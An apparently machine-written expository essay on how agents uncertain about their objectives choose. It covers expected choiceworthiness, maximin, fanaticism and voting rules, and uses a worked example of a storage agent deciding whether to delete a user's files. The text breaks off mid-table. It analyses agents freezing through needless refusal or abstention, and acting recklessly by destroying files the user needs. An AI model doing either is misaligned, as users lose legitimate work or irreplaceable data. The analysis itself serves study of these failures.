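# Why agents uncertain about their objectives sometimes freeze and sometimes act recklessly

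## Objective uncertainty and its two failures

Objective uncertainty is uncertainty about which goal, value or instruction an agent should serve, rather than about the facts. A doctor may know which disease a patient has and still not know whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one. People face this uncertainty when moral views conflict, and machines face it when a designer or user has described a goal imperfectly. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers several rules for such cases. Two agents with the same beliefs can follow different rules, with the result that one does nothing when it should act and the other confidently does great damage.

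Moral philosophy has the clearest examples, because philosophers can stipulate that the facts are settled. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she does not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. With software, the uncertainty is usually about what somebody meant. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and context together leave several courses of action open and a language-model agent cannot reliably infer which one the user intended. By this definition, the same words can be underspecified in one setting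 and clear in another.

A robot can also freeze when its objective is clear. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) addresses the "robot freezing" problem, in which a robot trying to cross a crowd predicts so cautiously where each pedestrian might step that every route seems blocked, and it stops. Learning more about what its owner wants would not help, because the robot needs a better model of the crowd, including how people make way for it.

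The boundary is less sharp in practice. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. An assistant unsure whether it may delete a file is often in the same position.

### Telling failures from bad luck

The outcome is a poor standard for judging whether an agent was frozen or reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. We would blame Jill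 for prescribing B even if it turned out to be the cure.

An agent's *credence* in a hypothesis is the probability the agent gives it. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the agent's credence in each. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. So Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she can be certain is not the best.

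The same reasoning applies to doubts about the objective. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne the whole vial yields 50 units of welfare, giving it all to Charlotte yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. The expected value is therefore 50 if she gives everything to either patient and 73.5 if she splits the drug. MacAskill and colleagues call giving the whole vial to either patient morally reckless, "given her credences", even though one of those two choices is certain to be right.

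These cases suggest using *expected loss* as a benchmark. An option's expected loss is how far its expected value falls below that of the best available option, by the agent's own credences. An agent *freezes* when it does nothing, stalls or refuses even though some available action is better by its own credences and stakes. It acts *recklessly* when it takes an action whose possible losses, weighted by their probability, outweigh the gains. Recklessness, unlike freezing, depends on the action's own balance of gain and loss rather than on a comparison with the alternatives, so an agent can pick a second-best action without being reckless.

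Whether an action is reckless cannot depend only on the agent's own credences, because an agent that had become 99.9 per cent sure on thin evidence could then cause damage without counting as reckless. Philosophers therefore distinguish what someone ought to do given their beliefs from what they ought to do given their evidence. An action is also reckless if it would be unjustified under the credences a reasonable person would form on the same evidence.

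Caution is not in itself a failure by this benchmark. Jill is not frozen when she declines to gamble on B or C, but she would be if she withheld all three drugs because she lacked certainty. Francis gives an everyday example in a *Summary* of work on small probabilities. Walking to the shops carries a slight risk of being killed by a car, but staying at home until the toilet paper runs out would be unreasonably timid. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that lingers in the part of a grid it has already mapped while its battery runs down, because its designer set the penalty for uncertainty slightly too high. Whether that is paralysis or prudence depends on whether the uncertainty justifies a penalty of that size.

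Decision theorists also use "reckless" in a narrower sense. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Recklessness in the ordinary sense doesn't require tiny probabilities or enormous stakes.

### The storage example

Suppose a user tells an agent to free storage space, and the agent finds a large folder of old files. It considers three hypotheses. Under H1, with credence 0.90, the user wants the old files gone. Under H2, with credence 0.09, the user still needs some of them. Under H3, with credence 0.01, the files are under legal hold, meaning the user must preserve them unaltered for a court case or investigation. H3 concerns the files rather than the user's wishes, but it belongs on the list because it changes what the agent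 must do to serve the user.

| Option | H1 (0.90) | H2 (0.09) | H3 (0.01) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −200 | −200 | −11 | −200 |
| Archive | 6 | 4 | −50 | 5.26 | −50 |
| Ask first | 8 | 2 | −2 | 7.36 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Archiving moves the files to slower, cheaper storage, which frees most of the space and keeps them retrievable, but moving records under legal hold can itself cause trouble. The payoffs in the row for asking apply if the user answers truthfully, the agent then takes the best option for the true hypothesis, and the interruption reduces the payoff by 2. Doing nothing, the *null action*, leaves everything as it was and always has a payoff of zero.

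The expected values follow directly:

- Delete: 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × (−200) + 0.01 × (−200) = 9 − 18 − 2 = −11
- Archive: 0.90 × 6 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × (−50) = 5.4 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 5.26
- Ask first: 0.90 × 8 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 7.2 + 0.18 − 0.02 = 7.36
- Do nothing: 0

Deletion is reckless because its weighted loss of 20 exceeds its weighted gain of 9. Doing nothing is freezing, with an expected loss of 7.36. Archiving is neither reckless nor a case of freezing. It is worth 2.10 less than asking, but its gains comfortably exceed its losses.

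Small changes to the set-up turn these failures into sound choices. If the agent could only delete the files or leave them alone, it would be right to leave them alone, because that is worth 0 and deletion is worth −11. If its credence in H1 rose to 0.995, with the remainder split as before, deletion would be the better choice, worth 8.95 compared with 7.97 for asking. An agent that deleted the files with that credence, based on good evidence, might still destroy something the user needed, but that would be bad luck. At credences in H1 between about 0.952 and 0.990, deletion is better than doing nothing but worse than asking.

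The verdicts in this example do not depend on the agent being indifferent to risk, as expected value assumes. An agent may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone, and MacAskill and his co-authors allow rules that do this. A simple one starts from an option's worst payoff and adds each improvement on it, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Under this rule, asking scores 6.78, archiving 4.55, doing nothing 0 and deletion −29.9, which is the same order as under expected value.

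### One set of credences, three rules

An agent might act only on its most likely hypothesis. Philosophers call the moral version of this rule My Favorite Theory. H1 is by far the most likely hypothesis, and deletion has the highest payoff under H1, so the agent deletes. It ignores the 200 points at risk, and would do the same if 200,000 were at risk.

An agent that maximises expected value asks, partly because an answer can change what it does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent with no way of learning more about its objective can replace all the candidates with their average and behave exactly as before, so its uncertainty makes no difference to what it does. An agent that can ask may delete after one reply and hold back after another. In the storage example, an answer would bring the expected value to 9.36 before counting the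 interruption, against 5.26 for archiving, the best the agent can do on its own. It should therefore ask as long as the interruption lowers the value by less than 4.10. Deployed agents are not good at this calculation. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, reports that they lack robust ways to notice the gap and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

A third agent judges each option only by its worst case, the lowest payoff it could bring under any hypothesis on the list. It picks the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The worst cases are −200, −50, −2 and 0, so the agent does nothing. It gives up 7.36 in expectation to avoid what it considers a 1% chance of losing 2.

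All three agents hold the same credences and accept the same payoffs. More evidence would not lead them to the same choice unless it nearly settled which hypothesis is true, because the maximin agent will not act while H3 remains among the hypotheses it considers.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to build a robot that doubts its own instructions. In its main example, an engineer writes a reward function, the numerical score a robot tries to maximise, with only dirt, grass and a target in mind. The robot later meets lava. Since the training maps contained no lava, any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot should allow that lava might carry a heavy penalty. This gives it a range of candidate objectives but does not tell it how to plan. If it plans on their average, it ignores how much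 they differ. The robot in the paper instead planned for the worst candidate, and it mostly kept off the lava in simple maps where it could identify each type of terrain. The paper acknowledges that the same robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" that its designer had never mentioned.

The choice of zero point creates a further difficulty, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in their appendix. When they set the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate objective, a robot with very uncertain estimates tended to stay where it was. They consider this desirable, but it results from the choice of zero as much as from the danger. If every payoff in the storage table is instead measured relative to asking, asking scores zero under all three hypotheses. Doing nothing now scores −8, −2 and 2. Its worst case is therefore −8, compared with −48 for archiving and −202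 for deleting, so the maximin agent asks. Every expected value drops by 7.36, which leaves their order unchanged. In the robot experiments, the best-performing zero point was the average of what the robot had encountered in training, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

Maximising expected value requires the payoffs to be on a *common scale*, so that 10 points under H1 and 10 points under H2 represent the same amount at stake. This is plausible for one user's files, since wasted space and lost work could both be measured in hours or money. It is much less plausible for rival moral theories. The choice of scale can change the decision. Dividing every payoff under H2 and H3 by twenty keeps the ranking of options within each hypothesis the same, but makes deletion the best choice overall, with an expected value of 8.0 against 7.2 for asking.

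Much of this work uses the null action both as an option and as a baseline. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes one measure of an action's impact as the change it makes, compared with doing nothing, to the reward an agent could go on to earn. Inaction can still cause harm when it is the baseline. The zeros in the storage table are an assumption, and they would be wrong if the disk filled up overnight.

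### Six positions

Besides following the most likely hypothesis about its objective, an agent has six options with serious support. It could weigh every objective by its probability and its stakes, give each objective limited influence over the decision, or act only where the candidate objectives agree. It could also plan for the worst plausible objective, as *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes in a formal model, limit how much it changes and how hard it optimises, or ask a person and defer to the answer. Advocates of these options disagree about whether stakes under different objectives can be compared, whether inaction is safe, and whether a competent person will be there to ask. For language models, there is also an empirical dispute about whether uncertainty explains these failures. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines when agents should hold back,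 counts needless abstention as a failure of calibration, but a model might refuse a harmless request, or overstep a clear one, without any internal state that amounts to uncertainty about the objective.

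## Weighing every objective by its probability and its stakes

The most prominent rule for choosing under moral uncertainty is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for taking it, under a particular moral theory or, for a machine, a particular candidate objective. The agent multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by its credence in that theory, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ, the total is

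EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where P(T₁) is the agent's credence in T₁ and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A under T₁. The expected values in the storage example come from this formula, with H1, H2 and H3 as the theories.

### The case for the rule

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts. Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain, and nobody switches to another account because the unknown fact concerns biology. A different rule for uncertainty about values would need a justification. Moral claims can be assigned probabilities even if moral truths hold necessarily. The thousandth decimal digit of π is also necessary, yet someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7.

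The analogy is most persuasive when an agent cannot tell which kind of uncertainty it has. If doubts about facts and doubts about values called for different rules, Sophie would need to know whether her doubts about eating chicken concern the bird's experiences or the nature of personhood, and finding out might be worth a lot of effort. MacAskill and Ord find this implication bizarre. The storage agent would have the same problem, since H2 concerns the user's wishes and H3 concerns a legal fact.

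The rule also accounts for the stakes. Suppose someone could spare one group of people a serious harm by inflicting a slightly smaller harm on another group. This person has 51 per cent credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 49 per cent credence that it is much worse. Intervening is slightly better on the more likely view but a grave wrong on the other. MacAskill and Ord think it would be morally reckless to intervene on the basis of a two-point difference in credence.

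Another problem with My Favorite Theory, which ignores stakes, is that its choice depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Suppose the storage agent distinguishes eleven reasons why the user might want the old files gone, and treats each as a separate hypothesis. Its credence of 0.90 in H1 splits into eleven parts of about 0.082 each, which makes H2, at 0.09, the most likely hypothesis. The agent now archives the files instead of deleting them, although it has learned nothing. Splitting a hypothesis this way does not change expected choiceworthiness.

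An agent could avoid this problem by choosing whichever option is most likely to be right, but MacAskill and Ord show that this rule can leave it worse off for certain. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, which give option A scores of 4, 2 and 3, option B scores of 1, 3 and 4, and option C scores of 2, 4 and 1. Two of the three theories favour swapping A for B, two favour swapping B for C, and two favour swapping C for a fourth option, A′, with scores of 3, 1 and 2. If Ursula follows the rule, she makes all three swaps and ends up with an option that is worse than A under every theory. She would have kept A if she had maximised expected choiceworthiness, because A's expected score is 3.00 and B's is 2.68. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that My Favourite Theory and several other rules that avoid comparing stakes can likewise prescribe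 a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite choices, under every theory the agent gives any credence.

### Where the common scale comes from

The rule's main advantage is therefore that it compares stakes, but this requires an exchange rate between hypotheses. If the storage agent cannot ask, it should archive the files. But dividing the stakes under H2 and H3 by 20, which made deletion better than asking, also makes deletion better than archiving, by 8.0 to 5.4. Deletion becomes the better choice once the divisor exceeds about 5.5. An agent with the right credences and rankings could still destroy the files because its exchange rate was wrong.

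Some philosophers deny that stakes can be compared across moral theories. MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are easy. Peter Singer argues that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as leaving a child to drown. His view otherwise agrees with common-sense morality, so giving to the poor is plainly more important on his view than on the common-sense one. Similarly, utilitarianism and a version that leaves out Richard Nixon's wellbeing agree on the value of everybody else's. Other comparisons may be impossible, perhaps including the one between maximising total wellbeing and maximising average wellbeing. MacAskill and Ord accept that their rule does not apply when the theories can't be compared.

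MacAskill and colleagues show how one might estimate an exchange rate. Saving a child's life through a charity costs about $3,200. On the common-sense view, it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that amount, and it still seems wrong if the money would buy only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. So keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong. Anyone with a credence of 0.1 or more in Singer's view should therefore give. The intuition is much less certain for a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 0.01 might reasonably keep the money.

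They also think that what makes such comparisons true is that choiceworthiness is an absolute quantity, as some philosophers think mass is, so every theory places its options on the same scale. It follows that for any theory there is another with the same rankings and, say, a thousand times the stakes. They call these versions *amplifications* and treat each one as a distinct theory. Comparing two theories then means asking how much credence each amplification deserves.

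This turns an unknown exchange rate into ordinary uncertainty, but it gives great influence to the largest amplifications. Suppose the storage agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the stakes under H2 and H3 are a twentieth of those in the table, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that they are a thousand times those in the table. The average is 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 1.05 times the table's stakes, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.1 per cent chance. The agent therefore archives the files.

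### Fanaticism

A decision is *fanatical* when a very improbable hypothesis dominates it because the hypothesis involves enormous stakes. Suppose the storage agent, still unable to ask, adds a hypothesis H4 with credence 0.001, under which leaving any file intact costs 1,000,000 and deleting everything costs nothing. It reduces its other credences by a tenth of a per cent to make room. Alternatively, suppose that under H4 it is touching any file that costs 1,000,000. The expected values are:

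| Option | Without H4 | Leaving files intact costs 1,000,000 | Touching files costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −11 | −10.99 | −1,010.99 |
| Archive | 5.26 | −994.75 | −994.75 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The agent deletes everything under one version of H4 and does nothing under the other. The calculation is the same in both cases, except for which action the improbable hypothesis penalises. Much smaller credences in H4 would also be enough, about 1 in 60,000 to make the agent delete and about 1 in 190,000 to stop it from acting.

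Including both versions of H4 does not make the agent's choice sensible again. If each has a credence of 0.001, deleting and doing nothing each risk one loss of a million, and archiving risks both. Archiving, previously the best option, is now by far the worst. Doing nothing scores slightly better than deleting, but adding 1/90,000 to the credence in the version that penalises leaving files intact would reverse that.

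Each choice has the highest expected value given the agent's own credences and stakes, so neither counts as a failure by those standards. Anyone who calls the deletion reckless has to fault the credence, the stakes or the use of expected value. In this example the credence is clearly the mistake, because nothing in a request to free storage space supports H4. Moral theories with very high stakes are harder to dismiss. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. Doug is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, which strongly favours the lie. He gives the other 1 per cent to absolutism, under which lying is never permissible. If that means lying is infinitely bad, Doug should let the ten people die, however small his credence in absolutism.

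*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines the problem mathematically. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any set of theories and any set of options, one can add new theories, with a combined credence of at most k, that determine the whole ranking of options. This means that the rule ranks the options the same way using all the theories as it does using only the new ones, but differently using only the original ones. Since this must be possible for every set of theories and options, a rule is not fanatical merely because an unlikely theory can sometimes break a tie. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5 is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies religious belief.

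Maximising expected choiceworthiness is provably Pascalian, meaning that a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice. The proof adds a theory under which the options differ so much in choiceworthiness that its preferences prevail even when those differences are multiplied by a tiny credence. Maximin is also Pascalian because it ignores credences, so a single pessimistic theory can determine the choice.

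In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person. The other is behind a closed door and has an even chance of containing four people. The robot gives 0.99 credence to a form of utilitarianism that scores the closed room at −1 and the open room at −2. It gives 0.01 to a duty-based theory that scores the closed room at −10,000 and the open room at −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one, so the robot enters the open room, even though the theory it is almost certain of favors the closed one. This result depends on the scale assumed for the duty-based scores. If they were about 91 times smaller, the two rooms would have equal expected scores.

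Szabo and colleagues propose two less fanatical rules. Their *trimmed mean* discards the most extreme scores for each option, up to a share k of the credence at each end, before averaging. It is fanatical only for credences above k. Their *highest median* rule compares options by their credence-weighted median scores and is never fanatical. Both can do badly on the original storage example. Under the highest median rule, the agent deletes the files, because H1 has more than half the credence and so determines every median. Trimming 10 per cent or more from each end has the same effect, because it discards both of deletion's large losses. Trimming 5 per cent keeps H2 in the calculation, and the agent archives the files. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge a tension, since a rule becomes less fanatical by becoming less sensitive to stakes.

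### Two ways to get no answer

With infinite stakes, the formula may give no answer. If Doug gives some credence to absolutism about lying, he should also give some to a theory on which it is infinitely wrong not to save the ten people. MacAskill and Ord think that, more generally, an agent should have some credence in a theory that makes any given option infinitely good and some in a theory that makes it infinitely bad. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so no option would then have an expected choiceworthiness.

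When a rule gives no answer, the agent's behavior depends on its fallback. An agent that defaults to doing nothing will freeze regardless of the finite stakes, while one that defaults to the first option on its list might delete every file.

The agent could avoid this problem by giving these theories no credence, but MacAskill and Ord consider this overconfident. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, both defended absolute prohibitions. Zero credence would also mean that no evidence could change the agent's mind, even if everyone else came to accept absolutism after long reflection.

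*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines two ways to repair the arithmetic. An agent could subtract each option's probability of an infinitely bad result from its probability of an infinitely good one, and choose the option with the largest difference. Finite outcomes would then not matter. The agent would choose near-certain suffering on an enormous scale, with a minute chance of infinite value, over a guaranteed and astronomically large good. Alternatively, the agent could use *surreal numbers*, a number system in which an infinite quantity minus itself is zero. Every option then has a defined value, so the agent is no longer paralysed. But it is still fanatical, because any ordinary fraction of an infinite quantity exceeds every finite quantity.

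MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. For example, someone unsure of the facts should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They think whatever solves the problem in that case should also solve it for moral uncertainty. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings of options, with no amounts attached, and combining them with other theories by a voting method.

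They also suggest that Doug could suppose utilitarianism and absolutism agree on how bad it is to lie, rather than on how good it is to save a life. Utilitarianism counts the ten lives as a hundred times as important as the lie, so saving them would then matter a hundred times as much as lying does under absolutism. After subtracting the badness of the lie itself, Doug should tell it if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. That gives the intuitive answer, but only because a second theory with infinite stakes outweighs the first. Doug's 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism as he originally understood it does not affect the decision.

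Theories that cannot rank options create a different obstacle. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) begins with nihilism, the view that no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other. If an option's value is undefined under one of the theories in the sum, the whole sum is undefined, however small the credence in that theory. MacAskill calls this *infectious incomparability*, and it does not depend on nihilism. Suppose the storage agent gives 0.001 credence to a view on which the user's privacy and the preservation of records both matter but cannot be traded off. This view does not rank deletion against archiving, because deletion is better for privacy and archiving is better for preservation. The agent's overall comparison of the two is therefore undefined.

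MacAskill shows that an agent can make circular choices if it ignores theories that do not rank the options it is comparing. Suppose one theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, a third ranks C above A, and none ranks any other pair. Only one theory then counts in each comparison, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Another approach is to fill in the missing rankings with numbers and prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value however the gaps are filled. This works tolerably well when a theory leaves a few options unranked, but it fails when almost everything is unranked, because the missing numbers can be arbitrarily large. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01 per cent to a view on which different people's wellbeing cannot be compared. This person must choose between saving a hundred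 lives and preventing one headache. One way of completing the second view makes preventing the headache worth a trillion times as much as saving the lives, so the person cannot conclude that they should save the lives. This is the same problem as fanaticism, except that the huge number comes from a gap in the theory.

In his thesis, MacAskill reverses the order of the steps. The agent first works out what it would be rational to do under each theory alone, then combines the results. Under nihilism every option is permissible, so nihilism no longer affects the choice. The later book instead rescales the completed theory so that its scores have the same spread as utilitarianism's. The headache can then count for no more than the hundred lives do under utilitarianism, and the agent's far greater credence in utilitarianism determines the choice. MacAskill and colleagues report an objection from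 the philosopher Christian Tarsney. One theory might value only pleasure, while another values both pleasure and beauty and holds that the two cannot be compared. Intuitively, these theories agree about the value of pleasure, but the rescaling treats them as having no common measure. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this treatment may be right and that, if it isn't, the agent could rescale the two values within the second theory instead.

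### Borrowing a cure from decision theory

Baker tests whether the usual remedies for fanaticism under uncertainty about facts also work under uncertainty about moral theories. One remedy is to limit how good or bad anything can be, but an agent cannot impose that limit on the theories it is unsure about. On a view that adds up everyone's wellbeing, each additional happy person improves the world by the same amount, however many there are already. If the agent has any credence in that view, its calculation still includes unlimited stakes.

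Risk aversion is another possible remedy. The rule of squaring probabilities, applied earlier to the storage example, comes from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Under it, a 0.001 chance of gaining 1,000,000 would add 1 to an option's score instead of 1,000. But a gain of a billion would bring the figure back to 1,000, so the rule only raises the stakes needed for a fanatical result. It makes the problem worse for losses, because it almost doubles the weight of a one-in-a-thousand worst case. H4 would have even more influence on a storage agent that used the rule. Baker notes that avoiding fanaticism about losses requires an appetite for risk rather than an aversion to it.

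Another proposal, which Baker takes more seriously, leaves the theories as they are and limits the agent's own response to value. The agent converts each choiceworthiness score x into a utility of 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small scores and levels off at 100 and −100. In Baker's example, an agent has 0.99999 credence in a moderate theory that scores two options at 10 and 5, and 0.00001 in a theory that scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. Expected choiceworthiness favours the second option by about 15 to 10. After the conversion, the agent prefers the first by 9.97 to about 5.

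This function also gives sensible answers in the storage example, where the agent archives the files both without H4 and with either version of it. But that depends on the limit. If utility levels off at 20 instead of 100, the agent deletes the files even without H4, with an expected utility of 6.3 against 5.4 for archiving, because a loss of 200 now counts for only 20. A limit low enough to stop improbable catastrophes from controlling the decision can also make the agent underweight ordinary ones. Baker makes the same point with two theories of almost equal credence, one with 100,000 at stake and the other with 10,000. Both convert to a utility of almost exactly 100, so the agent follows the slightly more likely theory and ignores a tenfold difference in stakes.

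Baker also objects that an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure how risk-averse to be. If it weighs rival decision rules by their stakes, the rule without a limit will assign far more importance to the choice, and fanaticism will return in the choice between rules. Baker suggests that an advocate of the limit could deny that any further rule governs uncertainty about decision theory, so people should just follow the correct one. The designer of an artificial agent can stop the regress by building in one rule, but would still have to justify the limit it uses.

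An agent could also round very small probabilities down to zero. Baker notes that, under such a rule, a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of one penny is as good as a guaranteed penny. The result also depends on how the agent divides its hypotheses. With a threshold of 0.005, the storage agent would consider a legal hold with a probability of 0.01, but would ignore the hold if it split that probability among three possible court cases at about 0.0033 each.

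A more selective version excludes hypotheses that the agent *knows* to be false, even if it still gives them some credence. This seems right for H4 as a claim about a user's files, and for a stranger's promise of astronomical rewards in return for a wallet. Baker argues that it does not work for moral theories. Few people could claim to know that there are no absolute prohibitions, or that the distant future does not matter enormously. Amplifications are even harder to exclude, because they have the same rankings and explanations as the original theory. Excluding known falsehoods therefore suits outlandish factual claims much better than doubts about values, which weakens MacAskill and Ord's reply that a solution for one will work for the other.

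Rescaling all theories so that each theory's influence is proportional to its credence prevents fanaticism, but Baker objects that it also removes the sensitivity to stakes that made the rule attractive. Someone with equal credence in Singer's view and in Dudeism, a light-hearted creed of taking it easy, would have to give them equal weight. Most people would think that the risk of letting children die should count for more than the risk of missing an evening's bowling.

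Other proposals change how the agent assigns or compares values. Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes that the agent consider how much it desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to that option. The agent's own desires would then supply the common scale, and they need not grow in proportion to a theory's stakes. Fanaticism could still arise if those desires grew without limit.

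*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a decision theory based on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. The theory is meant to justify maximising expected value in ordinary cases, but not in cases that depend on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. Applied directly to the storage example, stochastic dominance does not rank any of the three options above another, because deletion has the best chance of reaching 10, archiving has the best chance of reaching 4, and doing nothing is the only option certain to avoid a loss.

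### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless in their narrow sense, which concerns tiny chances of enormous gains. It may be *timid*, permitting an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must be *non-transitive*, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

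A chain of trades shows why. Suppose someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They can exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then exchange that for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability of winning it by a tenth of a per cent. After 10,000 trades the prize is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is about 1 in 22,000. Accepting every trade, and therefore preferring the last ticket to the first, is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Refusing one of the trades, however large the prize, is timid. Someone who thinks that every trade is an improvement but that the last ticket is worse than the first has non-transitive preferences.

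A theory that is reckless in this sense can recommend sensible actions in ordinary cases, and a timid theory can recommend reckless ones. An agent that maximises expected value without limit follows a reckless theory, but it archives the files in the original storage example. The agent whose utility levels off at 20 follows a timid theory, and it deletes them.

A defender of expected choiceworthiness could accept fanaticism. Baker points out that research into theories with very high stakes would then become a priority, leading from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, and that people would have to live by whichever infinite-stakes theory came out ahead. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, instead treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside without being irrational when the values involved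 are huge, and notes that humans managed without it for most of their history. People can make that judgement case by case, but a program would need instructions about when to stop calculating and what to do instead. If those instructions amount to a ranking of risky prospects, Beckstead and Thomas's result applies to them too.

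## Giving each objective a limited say

An agent can also keep improbable objectives from dominating its decisions by basing each objective's influence on its credence in that objective, regardless of the stakes. Such rules need no exchange rate between objectives. Their methods come from elections, parliaments and markets. In the storage example, most of them lead the agent to delete the files, and one leads it to do nothing.

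### Following the favourite

Under My Favourite Theory, an agent follows only the moral theory it finds most credible. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule prescribes consistent choices over time without comparing value across theories. It also argues that the main rival rules either need such comparisons or are vulnerable to moral versions of a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Gustafsson later found that My Favourite Theory can also prescribe such a series, which weakens this defence.

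Their version sets two conditions for an option A to be acceptable. First, one of the theories with the highest credence must permit A, and if several theories tie, the agent must not have violated the theory that permits A more recently than the others. Second, if any theory requires another option B over A, a theory at least as credible must require A over B.

MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. Without the condition about recent violations, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, as one view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, as the other permits. The other condition uses less credible theories to choose between options that the most credible theory ranks equally. Neither condition changes what the storage agent does, because it has 0.90 credence in H1, which requires deletion.

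Gustafsson and Torpman also need a way to count theories, since splitting H1 into eleven versions changed what the agent did. They treat two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. The versions differ slightly about how much more it matters, but they all agree that utilitarianism is wrong about the choice she faces. Under My Favourite Theory, she should still follow utilitarianism, although she is 98 per cent sure that it is wrong about this choice.

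Gustafsson suggests grouping theories whose stakes can be compared, then maximising expected choiceworthiness within the group that has the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this doesn't help Tracy if her 98 versions can't be compared with one another. It would help the storage agent, but only by turning the rule back into maximising expected value, because the agent's hypotheses share a scale and so form a single group.

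### Elections among objectives

MacAskill proposes the *Borda count* for theories that rank options but don't measure how much better one is than another. Under each theory, an option earns a point for every option it beats. The agent multiplies these points by its credence in the theory, adds up the results across theories and picks the option with the highest total. An option can therefore win even if no theory ranks it first.

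Other theories do specify amounts, but their units may not be comparable. For these, MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*. The agent takes an option's score under a theory, subtracts the theory's average score across all the options, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. This gives every theory's scores the same spread, so no theory gains influence by using bigger numbers. The agent then weights each result by its credence in that theory and adds them up.

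| Option | Borda count | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 2.70 | 0.79 |
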